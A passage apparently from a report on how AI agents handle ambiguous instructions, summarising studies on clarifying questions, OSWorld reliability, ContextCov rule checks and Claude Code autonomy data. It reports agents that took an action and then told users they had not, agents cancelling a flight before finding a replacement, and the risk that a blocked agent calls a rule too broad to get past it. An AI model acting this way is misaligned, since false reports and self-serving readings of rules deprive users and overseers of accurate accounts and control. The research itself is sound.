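The agents were also no more careful when they could do damage. Across all types of task that called for stopping, they declined 63.0% of those that would change something and 62.0% of those that only required a report. The rule for when to ask depends on the loss from a mistake, so a well-designed agent would stop more often before a change than before a report.

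Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to "cancel the outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure". Several models cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. If there is no seat, the command could mean "cancel in any case" or "switch only if you can". A person would almost certainly mean the second, and an agent could respect both readings by looking for a seat before cancelling anything.

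In 115 runs, 2.6% of those that called for stopping, the agent took the action and then told the user that it hadn't. This is worse than an ordinary mistake, because a user who believes nothing has happened won't try to undo it.

### What clearer instructions would gain

The benefit of resolving an ambiguity depends on how many failures the ambiguity causes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured this with OSWorld, a set of tasks for agents that operate an ordinary computer. They ran each task three times and counted how often an agent succeeded all three times. Then they rewrote the instructions to state what success required and reran the tasks.

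In two further versions, the agent could retry a failed task up to five times. A simulated user either did not explain the failure or explained how the result differed from what the task required. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed in all three runs.

| Agent | Original wording | Clearer wording | Retries, no explanation | Retries with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
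| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Clearer wording helped GPT-5 and Claude slightly more than five extra attempts at the unclear version did. This suggests that many of their failures came from following a reading the test didn't accept. Kimi gained little from clearer wording alone, so its main difficulty was probably doing the tasks themselves.

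Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues took the extra information from the program that graded the results, and the agents didn't have to ask for it. The same gains in practice would require a user who knows every requirement and states it without being asked. Asking a real user would probably recover less of it. The retries are also a poor model for dangerous commands, because nobody can retry a deletion that has destroyed the only copy. Even with clearer wording, GPT-5 failed at least once on more than two-fifths of the tasks, so ambiguity explains only part of its unreliability.

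### ContextCov and the strictest reading

An agent that works for hours without supervision may have nobody to ask. Many programmers therefore write standing instructions in a file, often called AGENTS.md, that their coding agents read before starting. *CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns these instructions into executable checks. For example, it can convert "NEVER use npm run compile" into a small program that blocks the command and shows the agent the reason.

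When an instruction is ambiguous, ContextCov applies the strictest reading. For example, the tool pnpm installs software packages for JavaScript projects. An instruction to "use pnpm" could rule out only npm, the best-known alternative, or every other such tool, and it could apply to the whole project or only one folder. ContextCov blocks npm, yarn and bun throughout the project.

Sharma accepts that this will cause false alarms, such as blocking npm throughout a project when the programmer meant only the "backend" folder. Sharma argues that a person can correct a needless block by rewording the instruction or adding an exception, whereas a violation that gets through may go unnoticed for a long time. This is reasonable for a rule that only forbids things, but an agent that reads "Keep only the backups from this month" strictly would delete more.

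A programmer can read the generated check to see which reading ContextCov used. Sharma also suggests that a blocked agent could propose a correction to the instructions. A person should approve any such change, because models sometimes choose the reading that suits their goal, and a blocked agent might call a rule too broad just to get past it.

In a test on 12 software projects, ContextCov flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. People examined 384 of them and agreed with 82.81%, which leaves 66 false alarms. Sharma doesn't separate the false alarms caused by strict readings from those caused by other mistakes. The sample also came from existing code, so it is weak evidence of how often the system would wrongly block a command.

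Sharma then gave a coding agent 300 repair tasks. With ContextCov, 88.3% of its final changes broke none of the rules, compared with 67.0% when the agent only read the instructions. It also solved more of the tasks, 57.3% compared with 53.0%. But Sharma used ContextCov's own checks to identify broken rules, so a change that satisfied a check based on a misread instruction would count as compliant. A language model also wrote the test's instruction files from each project's documentation, and they may have been clearer than the notes programmers write for themselves.

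### How often coding agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 500,000 sessions, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic.

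Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping into groups. These are the most common.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third group is plainly about the meaning of a request. A choice between approaches may be a choice between readings if the approaches do different things, but often it must be a choice between plans for the same goal. The most common reason people interrupted, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or correct something. Some of those interruptions probably came after Claude misread a request without asking about it, but the categories don't show how many.

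By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. New users turn off this requirement in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used the agent for 750 sessions do so in over 40%. In those sessions, a question from Claude may be the only pause before a mistake. Experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, but an interruption can come too late to prevent a deletion.

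In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents using Claude, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 actions, and a clarifying question is most valuable before actions like these.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same. It advises against laws requiring a person to approve every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. It recommends tools that let users easily see what an agent is doing and step in. AWS's advice is narrower but easier to apply, because it ties the clarifying question to a specific disagreement between readings.

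Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The data also come from one company's agent between late 2025 and early 2026 and mostly concern programming. A more basic problem is that the study counts the questions Claude asked but not the ambiguous requests it received. If Claude asks about 50 requests, we can't tell whether it guessed on five others or on 500.

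The study also can't show that the questions helped, because it has no comparison group. Complex tasks contain more ambiguities, take longer and probably come from more experienced users, and any of these could change both the number of questions and the result. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models and the product may have improved over the same months, so this doesn't mean that people should intervene less.

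Similarly, a report of a single accident, such as an agent destroying data, is evidence about ambiguity only if it quotes the command and the command can be read more than one way. The DWIM story fails this test because the user's command was clear and DWIM replaced it with a different one.

A developer could test whether asking helps by randomly assigning sessions to two groups. In one, the agent would ask whenever it found two readings with different effects. In the other, it would save a snapshot of the files to limit any damage, then act on the likelier reading. The developer could then compare how often people undid the result and how much of their time the questions took.
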